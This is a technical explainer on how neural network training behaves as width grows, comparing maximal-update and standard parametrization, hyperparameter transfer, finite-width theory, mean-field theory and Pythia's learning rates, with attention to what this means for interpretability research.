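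*Tensor Programs V* rewrites μP without multipliers and adds a version for Adam. In the table, n is the width and η is a constant. SP would use a learning rate of η in every row.

| Weights | Initial variance, SP | Initial variance, μP | Gradient descent rate, μP | Adam rate, μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1/(number of inputs) | 1/(number of inputs) | η × n | η |
| Hidden | 1/n | 1/n | η | η/n |
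| Output | 1/n | 1/n² | η/n | η/n |

The Adam column is easier to explain because Adam moves every weight by roughly the learning rate, however small its gradient. A neuron in a later hidden layer or a logit adds up n such changes, mostly in the same direction, so the learning rate has to fall as 1/n. A neuron in the first hidden layer adds up a fixed number of changes, so its learning rate doesn't have to change with width.

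With ordinary gradient descent, the learning rate each layer needs also depends on the size of its gradient. Gradients reach the hidden layers through output weights of size 1/n. For the hidden weights, this factor cancels the effect of summing over n terms, so a constant rate works. The input weights have no such sum, so their rate must rise with n. The gradients of the output weights are the features, which have a size of about 1, so the rate for these weights must fall as 1/n.

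Suppose engineers have tuned a transformer of width 256 and want one of width 4,096, which is 16 times as wide. At the base width, the output weights are initialized with a standard deviation of 1/16, or 0.0625. At the larger width, SP shrinks this 4-fold, to 0.0156, and μP shrinks it 16-fold, to 0.0039. Both rules shrink the standard deviation of the hidden weights 4-fold.

Suppose the Adam learning rate at width 256 is 0.001 and the activations are about 1. One step can then shift a hidden neuron by up to 256 × 0.001, or about 0.26. At width 4,096, the same rate could shift it by up to 4.1, which is likely to wreck training. Standard parametrization (SP) uses a single rate, so cutting it 16-fold would bring the maximum shift back to 0.26 but would also make the word embeddings learn 16 times more slowly. Maximal update parametrization (μP) cuts the rate 16-fold for the hidden and output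 weights and leaves it at 0.001 for the embeddings.

Transformers also need a change to attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words the model draws on. Attention scores each pair of words with an inner product of two vectors of dimension d. Engineers normally divide this score by √d, which suits independent vectors. Training makes the two vectors correlated, so their inner product grows like d, and *Tensor Programs V* therefore divides by d instead.

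### Copying settings from a narrow network to a wide one

The practical motive for this work is hyperparameter transfer. Engineers choose hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, before training. Finding good ones takes many trial runs, which are too expensive for a very large model. Under μP, the best values stay nearly constant as the network widens, so engineers can tune a narrow version and copy the settings to the wide one.

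*Tensor Programs V* tried this on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. The search for good settings used a version with about 40 million parameters and a width of 256, and took 7% as much compute as training the full model. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings, and performed about as well as the published GPT-3 model twice its size. The comparison with the rerun was not entirely fair, because the rerun used a different kind of attention by mistake and the μP model trained at higher numerical precision.

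Copying settings under SP can fail badly even when the increase in width is small. In *Tensor Programs V*, when a translation model used settings copied from a version a quarter as wide, training diverged under SP and worked under μP. But settings that mainly prevent overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay, are not expected to transfer even under μP, according to the paper, because they depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the model.

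*Tensor Programs V* argues that learning-rate transfer is useful only because the best learning rate settles at a modest width while the learned function keeps changing as the network gets wider. If the small model already computed the same function as the large one, nobody would have a reason to train the large one. The paper leaves open why the learning rate settles before the function does. Successfully copying a learning rate from width 256 to width 4,096 is therefore very little evidence that the two models share a circuit.

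### The spectral condition

Yang and colleagues replaced the lists of exponents with one condition that applies to every layer. It uses the spectral norm of a matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. Both the initial weight matrix and each update to it should have a spectral norm of order

√(fan-out / fan-in),

where fan-in is the number of inputs to the layer and fan-out is the number of its outputs.

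A vector of m activations, each of size about 1, has length about √m. A layer that keeps activations at this size must therefore scale the vector's length by about √(fan-out/fan-in), where fan-in and fan-out are the layer's numbers of inputs and outputs. A weight update that stretches vectors by the same factor changes the layer's features by an amount of order 1, but only if the incoming activations point in the direction the update stretches most. They generally do, because gradient descent builds each update from the incoming activations.

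The condition gives the μP rule for the output weights. A layer with n inputs and one output should have a spectral norm of about 1/√n. A row of n random weights with standard deviation σ has a norm of about σ√n, so σ must be 1/n and the variance 1/n². SP sets σ to 1/√n, which makes the norm about 1, or 64 times too large at a width of 4,096.

It also clarifies the common claim that the weights of very wide networks hardly move. In a square hidden layer, a random initial matrix with a spectral norm of about 1 has entries of about 1/√n. An update with the same norm has entries of about 1/n, because its effect is concentrated in a few directions. At width 4,096, these sizes are 0.016 and 0.0002. Each weight barely changes, yet the features change substantially. In the experiment with airplanes and cars, the overall weight change, computed entry by entry, shrank with width under μP even though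 the feature change did not. A researcher who compares two saved copies of a network weight by weight could mistake a feature-learning network for a lazy one.

Several recent papers use the condition to extend μP beyond gradient descent and Adam. *Extending μP* (Gupta, Ngom and colleagues, 2026) derives learning rates for six optimizers. AdamW, ADOPT and Sophia need the same 1/n correction in hidden layers as Adam. Shampoo needs none in hidden layers of equal width, and a recent version of Muon has the correction built in. In tests on small language models based on NanoGPT and Llama 2, the best learning rate carried over from narrow models to wide ones. The derivation assumes the batch size (the number of examples in each training step) stays fixed as the model grows, but engineers usually want larger batches for larger models.

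Gupta and colleagues' sixth result, that LAMB needs no correction for width, is less secure. LAMB scales each layer's update to match the overall size of its weights, and Yang and colleagues had already criticized updates of this kind. A random matrix spreads its size over many directions, while an update concentrates in a few, so matching their overall sizes makes the update about √n times too strong in a layer of width n. Gupta and colleagues treat overall size and strength as equivalent measures of a weight matrix when they derive the LAMB result, but the two differ for a random square matrix. The best learning rate for LAMB still transferred across widths in their experiments, so any error was too small to show at the widths they tested.

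Infinite-width reasoning can also fail at practical sizes. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) derives μP scaling for the SOAP optimizer by assuming that gradients occupy only a few directions. With realistic widths and large batches, SOAP amplifies tiny components of the gradient until its update occupies all directions of the matrix. None of the other scaling rules the paper tried for SOAP gave satisfactory transfer. Muon raises a related problem, and *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (2026) looks for a way to keep the weights within the spectral condition throughout training.

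New architectures can also need new scaling rules. In *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale*, Liu and Gu (2026) studied a language-model design that carries a running memory from word to word, with gates that control what it keeps. They found that the gate weights need a learning rate proportional to 1/√n, which differs from the usual μP rule. They also cite Vankadara and colleagues (2024), who showed that neither the original μP recipe nor the spectral condition produces feature learning in Mamba, another design with a running memory. An interpretability researcher who reads that a model "uses μP" may want to check whether someone derived the rule for that architecture.

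### Cities and states in word vectors

Feature learning in this technical sense requires only that activations change during training. Yang and colleagues call this change necessary for any reasonable notion of feature learning, including the kind that produces features a person can interpret. The definition doesn't settle whether the change produces anything meaningful, but a further result from Yang and Hu's Word2Vec experiment gives some evidence that it can.

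Yang and Hu's network had one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. It averaged the words around a gap in a sentence from Wikipedia and learned to distinguish the missing word from words drawn at random. They used a word's hidden activations as its vector. They could compute the infinite-width version exactly because an infinitely wide linear network under μP behaves like a finite one with carefully chosen starting weights.

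The word vectors for major US cities and states were plotted along the directions in which they varied most. In the NTK limit, the names were scattered essentially at random. Under μP, the cities and states formed separate groups, even though the training task hadn't labelled any word as a city or a state. These groups were more distinct in the infinite-width limit than at width 64.

On the analogy test, a μP network of width 256 scored 41.6%, within two percentage points of the infinite-width network. These results come from a very simple network, and a plot of word vectors falls far short of identifying a circuit, but they illustrate the base-width problem. If the two rules coincide at width 64, a researcher who noticed cities and states beginning to separate in that network could not tell whether widening it would sharpen or erase the pattern.

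## Why networks under standard parameterization still learn features in practice

In Yang and Hu's theory, a very wide network under standard parameterization (SP) is lazy if its learning rate falls at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the width, and unstable otherwise. Yet most networks are trained under SP and still learn features.

The learning rates that work best in practice don't fit the theory either. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025) searched for the best rate at many widths in image classifiers and language models. As the width n grew, the best rate usually fell much more slowly than 1/n, often close to 1/√n. Between widths 256 and 4,096, a 1/n rule cuts the rate 16-fold, while a 1/√n rule cuts it only 4-fold. In theory, rates that high should make training fail in the wider networks. Haas and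 colleagues conclude that the logits do grow with width, as the theory predicts, but that this growth is often harmless.

### Two explanations that fall short

Haas and colleagues found that the gap between predicted and actual learning rates was larger in networks with a single hidden layer, after just one pass through the data. This counts against the explanation that real networks are too narrow for infinite-width theory to apply, and that small departures from the theory could build up over many layers or training steps. Haas and colleagues then examined two more specific explanations.

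The first explanation involves a "catapult", which Lewkowycz and colleagues described in 2020. Gradient descent overshoots when the learning rate is too high for the curvature of the loss. In a network of finite width, a moderately excessive rate can make the loss rise for a few steps while the curvature falls, until the curvature is low enough for training to stabilize. This might keep SP networks stable at high learning rates. Haas and colleagues analyzed the same toy model, a linear network with one hidden layer and a squared-error loss, under SP. They found that the curvature kept growing unless the learning rate fell as 1/n, and simulations showed the same result. A catapult may let a network train at a somewhat higher rate at any one width, but it doesn't change how the maximum stable learning rate scales with width. This evidence comes from a very simple model, so it is weaker than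 their evidence on the second explanation, which they tested in transformers.

The prediction that logits blow up depends on weight changes staying aligned with the activations they multiply. Everett and colleagues suggested in 2024 that this alignment might weaken over a long training run. If it disappeared, the products would add up only to order √n, and a learning rate of 1/√n would keep the logits stable, which would account for the whole gap.

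Haas and colleagues measured the ratio of each weight change's effect on the incoming activations to the largest effect that a matrix of the same spectral norm could have. A loss of alignment would make this ratio fall as 1/√n, where n is the width. In transformers under standard parameterization, the ratio declined somewhat during training but barely depended on width, even after about 2,000 batches. Everett and colleagues had measured the alignment of the full weight matrices, in which the much larger random initial weights hide the effect of the changes.

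### Why growing logits can be harmless

Cross-entropy loss depends on the logits f only through the probabilities p, which the softmax formula computes from them:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / [exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + … + exp(fₖ)].

The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer. Its derivative with respect to the logit fᵢ is

pᵢ − yᵢ,

where yᵢ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other answer. This error signal always lies between −1 and 1, however large the logits become. With a squared-error loss, the derivative is fᵢ − yᵢ (up to a constant), which grows along with the logit.

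Suppose a wide network has to choose between two answers and gives the wrong one a logit of 100 and the correct one a logit of 0. Under cross-entropy, the error signal for the wrong answer is 1, only twice what it would be if the network were undecided. Under squared error it is 100, so the next gradient step is far too large. That step makes the logits and activations even larger, and the error keeps growing with each step.

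Applying a softmax before squared error does not solve the problem. The derivative then includes the slope of the softmax, which is almost zero when the logits are far apart, so the network stops learning. With cross-entropy, this slope cancels out of the derivative.

### Three ranges of learning rate

Haas and colleagues write the learning rate under SP as a constant times n^(−c) and work out how each part of the network scales with width. Their result covers ordinary gradient descent over a fixed number of steps, in networks with at least two hidden layers. Under cross-entropy, for c between 1/2 and 1, training changes

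- the logits by about n^(1−c)
- the activations in the second and later hidden layers by about n^(1/2−c)
- the activations in the first hidden layer by about n^(−1/2−c).

The table gives the orders of magnitude at a width of 10,000.

| c | Learning rate | Logits | Later hidden layers | First hidden layer | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | Stable, lazy | Stable, lazy |
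| 3/4 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.00001 | Controlled divergence | Unstable |
| 1/2 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 0.0001 | Controlled divergence, features learned | Unstable |
| Below 1/2 | Above 0.01 | Blow up | Blow up | n/a | Unstable | Unstable |

In the middle range, which Haas and colleagues call controlled divergence, the logits grow without bound as the network widens, but the activations and gradients stay stable. Squared error has no such range, so with that loss, training fails at large enough widths if the learning rate falls more slowly than 1/n.

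At c = 1/2, the edge of this range, every hidden layer after the first changes by an amount that doesn't depend on width. Yang and Hu had set this case aside as unstable, and their mathematical framework cannot handle quantities that grow without limit. Haas and colleagues avoid this problem by tracking the logits divided by their growth rate and applying the softmax at the end. For learning rates above the edge, they give a scaling argument instead of a full proof. Activations grow from layer to layer and enlarge the gradients, which then enlarge the activations further at the next step.

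The exception in an SP network is the first hidden layer, whose activations change by only about 1/n at c = 1/2. In the infinite-width limit, this layer is lazy and stays random while the layers above it learn features. The same applies to the word embeddings in a language model. Widening is therefore more likely to disrupt a circuit that depends on learned embeddings than one that depends only on later layers.

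Growing logits also make a very wide network at this edge assign almost all probability to one answer for a training example after a single step on it. Haas and colleagues suggest this may partly explain why networks trained under SP are often overconfident.

### Tests on image classifiers and language models

To test these predictions, Haas and colleagues trained fully connected networks up to width 16,384 for one pass over image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and MNIST. In deep networks trained with gradient descent, the highest stable learning rate fell with width n, roughly as 1/√n under cross-entropy and 1/n under squared error. The best learning rate was often at or near this limit. On CIFAR-10, the best rate at first fell more slowly than the limit, but had reached it by width 16,384.

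They also directly measured the effect of training on each hidden layer of a two-hidden-layer network, trained on CIFAR-10 with a learning rate proportional to 1/√n, where n is the width. The effect on the second hidden layer was the same at every width, while the effect on the first fell as 1/n. Both trends were already clear at widths up to 512, so the theory is useful even for networks of moderate width.

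Shallow networks fitted the theory less well. On MNIST, networks of two to four layers, counting the output layer, could train with learning rates that did not fall with width. The theory predicts this for two layers, because there are no weights between hidden layers that could blow up. With three or four layers, training can apparently limit this growth at these widths, partly by switching off some ReLU neurons. The 1/√n limit became clear with six layers or more.

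Linear networks are a useful control because they can compute only linear functions, however their features change. On MNIST with cross-entropy, they remained stable at high learning rates, as nonlinear networks did, but their best rate fell roughly as 1/n. This supports the view that high rates work best in nonlinear networks because they allow feature learning, not simply because training remains stable.

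The choice of loss also mattered less under μP than under SP. In eight-layer networks under SP, squared error did much worse than cross-entropy. Under μP, where the logits don't blow up, it was competitive and often better. This suggests that cross-entropy's advantage depended on the scaling rule, and that it isn't simply the better loss for classification.

Networks can do worse on new examples when their first layer stops learning, as an experiment with an artificial task showed. Each input had 100 coordinates, but only the first two determined the answer, so a good first layer would pick out those two. Networks with two hidden layers did worse on new examples as they got wider, as the theory predicts if the first layer stays random and mixes the two relevant coordinates with 98 irrelevant ones. Networks with one hidden layer could use a learning rate that didn't fall with width, so their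 first layer kept learning and they continued to do well.

Haas and colleagues trained GPT-style transformer language models with six blocks at widths of 256, 1,024 and 4,096. The largest had 1.4 billion parameters, and the training runs were short, using about 1.4 billion words and word fragments. With gradient descent, both the best and the highest stable learning rates fell approximately as 1/√n, as they did in the deep image classifiers. Few language models use plain gradient descent, and the results with Adam are harder to interpret.

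### Adam and trainable LayerNorm parameters

With Adam, hidden layers learn by the same amount at every width if the learning rate falls as 1/n, as it does under μP. Under SP, the logits can still grow as √n with that learning rate because the output weights start larger. Adam therefore reaches the edge at a learning rate of order 1/n, whereas gradient descent reaches it at 1/√n. In deep image classifiers trained with Adam, the best learning rate fell approximately as 1/n.

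In transformers, however, Haas and colleagues found that Adam's best learning rate again fell roughly as 1/√n. They traced much of the difference to LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size and then multiplies each by its own trainable number. Each of these numbers acts on a single activation, so its effect does not involve a sum over n terms. Like the embeddings, these numbers need a learning rate that stays constant with width. A 1/n rule would leave them almost untrained in a wide model.

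When Haas and colleagues froze these numbers at their starting values, both the best learning rate and the highest stable one moved towards 1/n scaling. The 1/√n pattern thus seems to have different causes under the two optimizers. With gradient descent, it is the highest scaling at which the hidden layers remain stable. With Adam in a transformer, it looks like a compromise between hidden layers that need 1/n and other parameters that need a constant rate.

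The compromise is only partly understood. When Adam's learning rate scales as 1/√n, the scaling argument predicts that hidden-layer updates will grow as √n, outside the range that Haas and colleagues analyze. Normalization presumably offsets some of this growth, but they leave the details to future work. Their transformer results with Adam also come from only one training run per setting, and the 1/√n pattern depended on extra normalization inside the attention layers. Without it, the highest stable learning rate fell faster than 1/n, but they consider that experiment inconclusive.

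Vocabulary size complicates the picture further. With Adam at a rate proportional to 1/n, the logits in their language models did not grow with width as predicted. The initial output weights amplify a change in the features by a factor of about

1 + √(n/k),

where k is the number of possible answers. At a width of 4,096, this is about 21 for a ten-class image task but only 1.3 for a vocabulary of 50,000. This part of the logit growth should therefore appear in language models only when their width approaches the size of their vocabulary.

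### Feature learning as a correction for finite width

Before this work, physicists had proposed another reason why SP networks learn features. Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, start from the infinite-width limit in which features stay fixed. They then treat finite width as a correction, much as a physicist might start with particles that ignore one another and then add weak forces between them:

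trained network = infinite-width result + (first correction)/n + (second correction)/n² + …

The infinite-width result uses only the network's output and gradient at initialization, as in the linearized network described earlier. The first correction for finite width adds the second and third derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. With these terms, the neural tangent kernel changes during training and the network learns features.

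The correction accumulates from layer to layer, so its size depends on the depth-to-width ratio L/n, where L is the number of layers. Roberts and Yaida distinguish three cases:

- If L/n is close to zero, the neurons hardly interact and the network behaves like a kernel method.
- If L/n is small but not negligible, the network learns features, and the first correction describes it well.
- If L/n is much larger than 1, the network behaves chaotically, and its behaviour varies greatly from one random initialization to the next.

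Making a network deeper at the same width therefore increases feature learning, but also increases variation between training runs. Roberts and Yaida expect most practical networks to be in the middle case.

Yaida (2022), in *Meta-Principled Family of Hyperparameter Scaling Strategies*, extends the argument to a family of scaling rules with a setting s between 0 and 1. The NTK parameterization has s = 0 and μP has s = 1. The amount of feature learning is proportional to

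L / n^(1−s).

With s = 0 this is L/n, matching the earlier calculation for one hidden layer, where a training step changed the feature kernel by order 1/n. With s = 1 it does not depend on width, as expected under μP. For any s below 1, a network of fixed depth becomes lazy as it widens, but engineers can prevent this by adding layers. To offset a fourfold increase in width, they need four times as many layers if s = 0, and twice as many if s = 1/2.

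### Where the two accounts agree and differ

In both accounts, a network of fixed depth becomes lazy as it widens if its learning rate is low enough to keep the logits bounded. Roberts and Yaida argue that real networks avoid this because they are not wide enough relative to their depth. Haas and colleagues argue that real networks avoid it because they train at higher learning rates, where cross-entropy loss keeps training stable.

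The difference matters when someone widens a network without adding layers. Increasing the width from 256 to 4,096 at a depth of six reduces L/n 16-fold, and a finite-width correction shrinks by about the same factor. Haas and colleagues predict that feature learning in the later hidden layers does not decline with width when the learning rate is proportional to 1/√n, and their measurements on CIFAR-10 support this.

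That result is compatible with Roberts and Yaida's account, because their expansion concerns training in which the logits stay bounded. Their account should work best where high learning rates are impossible, as with squared error under SP. Consistent with this, Haas and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST with squared error, learned features in the input layer when narrow but not when wide. A narrow SP model may also learn features partly because it is narrow and partly because of its learning rate, and only the learning rate's contribution would remain if the model were widened at a fixed depth.

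### What Pythia's learning rates imply

Interpretability researchers often compare circuits across the sizes of Pythia, a suite of open language models. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) reports training eight sizes with Adam, all with the same data order and batch size. The first four columns below come from the published settings, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Model | Layers | Width | Learning rate | Width × rate | Layers / width |
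|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 0.00100 | 0.51 | 0.012 |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 0.00060 | 0.46 | 0.016 |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 0.00030 | 0.31 | 0.023 |
| 1.0B | 16 | 2,048 | 0.00030 | 0.61 | 0.008 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 0.00020 | 0.41 | 0.012 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 0.00016 | 0.41 | 0.013 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 0.00012 | 0.49 | 0.008 |
| 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 0.00012 | 0.61 | 0.007 |

If the learning rate is proportional to n^(−c), a plot of its logarithm against the logarithm of the width is a straight line with slope −c. The best-fitting line through all eight models gives c = 0.90, close to the 1/n rule. But this estimate depends heavily on the two smallest models, and leaving them out gives c = 0.66, which is closer to 1/√n than to 1/n.

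Width times learning rate, which limits how far one Adam step can shift a hidden neuron, stays between 0.31 and 0.61 across the suite and is only 1.2 times as large in the 12B model as in the 70M model. In theory, hidden layers should therefore learn at a similar pace at every size. The embeddings and LayerNorm parameters change in proportion to the learning rate alone, which falls 8.3-fold from the smallest model to the largest, so they learn more slowly in larger models.

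The finite-width account also predicts little loss of feature learning across the suite, because the larger models are deeper as well as wider. Width rises tenfold from the smallest model to the largest, but the ratio of layers to width falls only by a factor of 1.7. Roberts and Yaida derived their results mainly for plain fully connected networks, so this ratio is a rough guide for transformers. Comparing Pythia models can't distinguish the two accounts, because the suite never varies width alone over a wide range.

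These are the learning rates engineers used, and they may not be the best values. Biderman and colleagues largely followed the settings published for GPT-3. Haas and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.65 for the GPT-3 models, but batch size also varied across those models. Pythia's initialization also differs in detail from SP. If the embeddings started smaller in the wider models, their change relative to their starting size would fall by less than 8.3-fold.

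Even in the 12B model, the embeddings were far from frozen. Training took 143,000 steps, with a learning rate that gradually fell to a tenth of its peak. If every step had pushed an embedding entry in the same direction, the entry could have moved by about 9. Real updates partly cancel, but the embeddings could still change substantially.

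## What stays the same across widths under maximal-update parameterization

Under maximal-update parameterization (μP), every layer keeps learning however wide the network gets. This doesn't guarantee that networks of different widths learn the same things, but mean-field theory, which physicists developed for systems of many interacting particles, gives a reason to expect that they mostly do. It also predicts which of their properties should match.

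### Each neuron responds to the average of the others

Take a network with one hidden layer, written in mean-field form:

f(x) = (1/n) × [a₁φ(w₁·x) + a₂φ(w₂·x) + … + aₙφ(wₙ·x)].

Here wᵢ is the list of neuron i's input weights and aᵢ is its output weight. The learning rate is ηn, which keeps the neurons moving at a pace that doesn't depend on width. One gradient step on an input x then changes neuron i by

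Δaᵢ = −ηχ × φ(wᵢ·x)

Δwᵢ = −ηχ × aᵢ φ′(wᵢ·x) x,

where χ is again the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. The other neurons enter these formulas only through χ, which depends on the network's output, and the output is an average over all n neurons.

Deleting one neuron changes the average over all n neurons by about 1/n, or 0.0001 at a width of 10,000, so each neuron responds to an average that it hardly affects. The neurons start as independent random draws and all respond to the same average, so they continue to behave like independent draws from one distribution, which changes shape during training. Physicists call this relationship self-consistent because the average determines how the neurons are distributed, and that distribution must produce the same average.

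*Mean field sequence*, Dmitry and Lauren's 2026 introduction for interpretability researchers, compares a neuron to a neighbourhood bakery. A recession can close the bakery, but one bakery closing doesn't cause a recession, even though the economy is made up of such businesses.

In a deeper network, each neuron takes input from a whole layer of other neurons. *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2023) describes a version of the theory in which very wide layers influence one another only through averages, namely the feature kernels and similar kernels for the gradients. Given those averages, the neurons in each layer are again independent draws from one distribution.

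### Neurons trained alone against a fixed background

Dmitry and Lauren tested the loop on a toy problem with two inputs, using a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron has two input weights, so it can be plotted as a point in a plane. After ordinary training, the points formed a cloverleaf.

They then froze the trained network and trained 2,048 new neurons independently, each from its own random start, to fit the difference between the target and the frozen network's output. Plotted together, the new neurons formed the same clover-leaf. Combined into one network, they had a loss very similar to the original's. When they used the wrong background, from a network closer to the lazy regime, the new neurons failed to match it.

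A reader commenting on Dmitry and Lauren's post was surprised that new neurons fitted to the leftover error would rebuild the network instead of correcting it. The mean-field picture explains why they would. The post deals mainly with a Bayesian form of training, in which noise and a preference for small weights keep the fit slightly imperfect. This leftover error holds the original neurons in place, so new neurons fitted to it should settle into the same distribution.

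The experiment is a clear illustration but a limited test. The match between the two clouds of points is judged by eye, the task is tiny, and the post describes networks with one hidden layer as a special case with unusually simple neurons.

### What should match and what should not

If this picture is right, any average over neurons should approach a fixed value as the width grows. The network's output is one such average, so its loss curve and its predictions on individual inputs should converge. The feature kernels should converge too, as should the attention matrices when each head gets larger, because an attention score is an inner product over the head's dimensions. The distribution of neuron behaviours should also converge, so a histogram of activations should have the same shape at every large width.

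Individual neurons should not match across widths. Neuron 17 in a narrow network and neuron 17 in a wide one are no more alike than two neurons picked at random from the same layer. Swapping two neurons along with all their weights doesn't change a network's output, so the numbering is arbitrary. At most, a researcher can hope to find the same kinds of neuron in similar proportions.

A narrow network may also lack some of the rarer kinds of neuron. If one neuron in 1,000 detects some unusual pattern, a layer of width 128 has an 88% chance of containing no such neuron, while a layer of width 4,096 has a 2% chance. The two layers' kernels could still look alike, because a kernel averages over all the neurons in a layer and a few rare neurons barely change that average.

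In the comments on *Mean field sequence*, Dmitry argues that the mean-field picture doesn't need enough neurons to fill out the whole distribution, and that the output alone should be accurate to within about log(n)/√n on almost all inputs. But Dmitry adds that a narrow network relying on superposition, where features share neurons, is outside the usual mean-field setting and needs a heavily modified theory.

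### Measurements on images and text

Vyas and colleagues made the first broad test of these predictions in realistic networks. They trained μP networks of many widths and compared them throughout training. They widened the image classifiers by adding channels (filter outputs) to each layer, and widened the transformers while keeping the number of attention heads fixed.

| Dataset | Network | Training | Width at which behaviour settled |
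|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, 5 million small images | ResNet-18 | One pass | About 128 |
| ImageNet, about 1 million photographs | ResNet-18 | Four passes, with heavy random alterations to the images | About 512 |
| Wikitext-103, text from Wikipedia | Four-layer transformer | One pass, predicting masked words | About 4,000 |

They counted a property as consistent if its values at all larger widths stayed within a small interval. Nobody can train an infinitely wide network of this kind, so they used the widest network they trained as a stand-in. This comparison favours the next-widest networks, which may share the widest network's remaining errors, so they also checked that the gap between successive widths kept shrinking.

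Besides having similar losses, wide networks of different widths gave nearly the same logit for the correct answer on the same test image or masked word. On CIFAR-5m, a high learning rate and small batches made the loss fluctuate sharply, and early in training even these fluctuations lined up across widths, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Internal measurements were also similar across widths. In the last block of the image classifiers, the histogram of neuron inputs for a given image was bell-shaped before training and clearly not afterwards, but its new shape was almost the same at every width. The feature kernels and the transformers' attention matrices also converged as width increased.

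These internal comparisons are limited evidence about circuits. A feature kernel doesn't change when the whole activation space rotates, so two layers can have the same kernel while their individual neurons respond to different inputs. In the transformers, the histograms stayed close to bell-shaped after training, so their agreement means little more than a shared mean and spread.

The scaling rule mattered, as it did for the classifier widened from width 64. In a similar comparison by Vyas and colleagues, with a base width of 128, wider networks under the NTK parameterization trained more slowly and their kernels aligned less with the task. Transformers under standard parameterization (SP) did even worse. The widest ones failed to learn at the chosen learning rate, and the behaviour of those that did learn didn't change steadily with width. That comparison used one learning rate for all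 widths, so it doesn't show how consistent SP networks would be at the 1/√n rates that Haas and colleagues found to work.

### Where the agreement breaks

On ImageNet and on text, narrow networks kept up with the wide ones for a while and then fell behind, and the wider the network, the later this happened. The loss curves also agreed early and separated later in a run on 2.5 billion tokens (words and word fragments) from C4, a large collection of web text. The widths in the table therefore apply to particular training runs and are not fixed thresholds. A width of 4,000 may be enough for one pass through Wikitext-103 but far too small for training a modern language model.

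Vyas and colleagues fitted the late losses with the formula

loss = C × n^(−β) + D,

where C, β and D are constants for each task. The fit was excellent. This suggests that the loss is heading for a definite limit D, even where the widths still differ. But the exponent β varied by task and was well away from 1, the value that a simple correction for finite width would give.

Repeated data caused different problems. On a set of 200,000 images that the networks saw many times, the training losses never converged with width, although the test losses did. On a smaller set in which half the labels were noisy, test performance also differed between widths, and averages of several narrow networks sometimes beat averages of wider ones, even though wider networks usually do better.

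These results hold training length fixed as width grows. In practice, developers usually train larger models for longer, and theorists have begun to study how quickly training time can grow with width. Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, prove that a network can stay close to the mean-field limit throughout training with a number of neurons that grows only polynomially with the input dimension. Their proof covers one hidden layer and targets that depend on a single direction in the input. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) gives a guarantee for copying learning rates between widths as long as training time grows more slowly than the square root of the width. Under such a limit, a network 16 times as wide could train for somewhat less than 4 times as long,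 though neither result covers transformers.

### Why averaging narrow networks doesn't make a wide one

Two networks of the same width n differ because their random seeds give them different initial weights. The variance of their outputs shrinks as 1/n. Averaging the outputs of E networks with different seeds, known as ensembling, reduces the variance by a further factor of E.

Vyas and colleagues found that seed variance doesn't fully account for the difference in performance between narrow and wide networks. A large enough ensemble averages out seed variance, but at narrow widths the error left after ensembling was much larger than the error it removed, and a single wide network beat ensembles of narrower ones. They call this remaining error the bias of narrower width, and it was larger on the harder tasks.

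*A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) uses a simple model to show how such a bias can arise. The target is a combination of M features, but a network of width n can use only n random mixtures of them. If all the features are equally important, data are unlimited, and n is half of M, each network captures a random half of the target after long training, so 50% of the original squared error remains.

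Each of these networks misses a different half of the target, so the average output of infinitely many of them is the target at half its proper size. This leaves a squared error of one quarter, or 25% of the original. Ensembling removes the 25 percentage points of each network's error that were variance, but it can't reduce the error further. A single network twice as wide eventually reaches zero error.

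The same model reproduces the unusual exponents. Early in training, the gap between a finite and an infinitely wide network shrinks as 1/n. Later, it shrinks at a rate that depends on how the target is spread over easy and hard features. However, the model's features are fixed, so it cannot show that the same process causes the bias in networks that learn features.

Vyas and colleagues computed the neural tangent kernels of their trained CIFAR-5m classifiers, averaged over seeds. The kernels could learn patterns at nearly the same set of speeds at every width, but in narrower networks more of the task fell into the slow patterns. A narrow network of this sort therefore learns some parts of the task late, and a circuit that is missing from it may only be delayed.

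Bordelon and Pehlevan found that richer networks are closer to their infinite-width limit, so they need less width to approximate it. In Atanasov and colleagues' experiments, training curves at different widths lay closer together when the richness γ was higher. But even with strong feature learning, finite width changed how fast image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, and ensembling didn't correct this.

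### Attention heads and induction heads

Vyas and colleagues suggest that infinite-width networks could help explain several phenomena in real models, including induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence. They didn't look for induction heads in their own transformers. Later work has tested parts of the suggestion.

Engineers can widen a transformer by making each attention head larger or by adding more heads. *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics* (Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan, 2024) shows that the two methods lead to different limits.

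If the number of heads stays fixed and their size d grows under μP, all the heads in a layer end up doing the same thing. Because μP divides attention scores by d instead of √d, each score starts at about 1/√d, so a very large head starts out attending almost evenly to all tokens. The heads therefore start from the same pattern, receive the same training signal, and stay alike. In vision transformers with 16 heads, the variance between heads after 2,500 training steps fell roughly as 1/d² as d grew.

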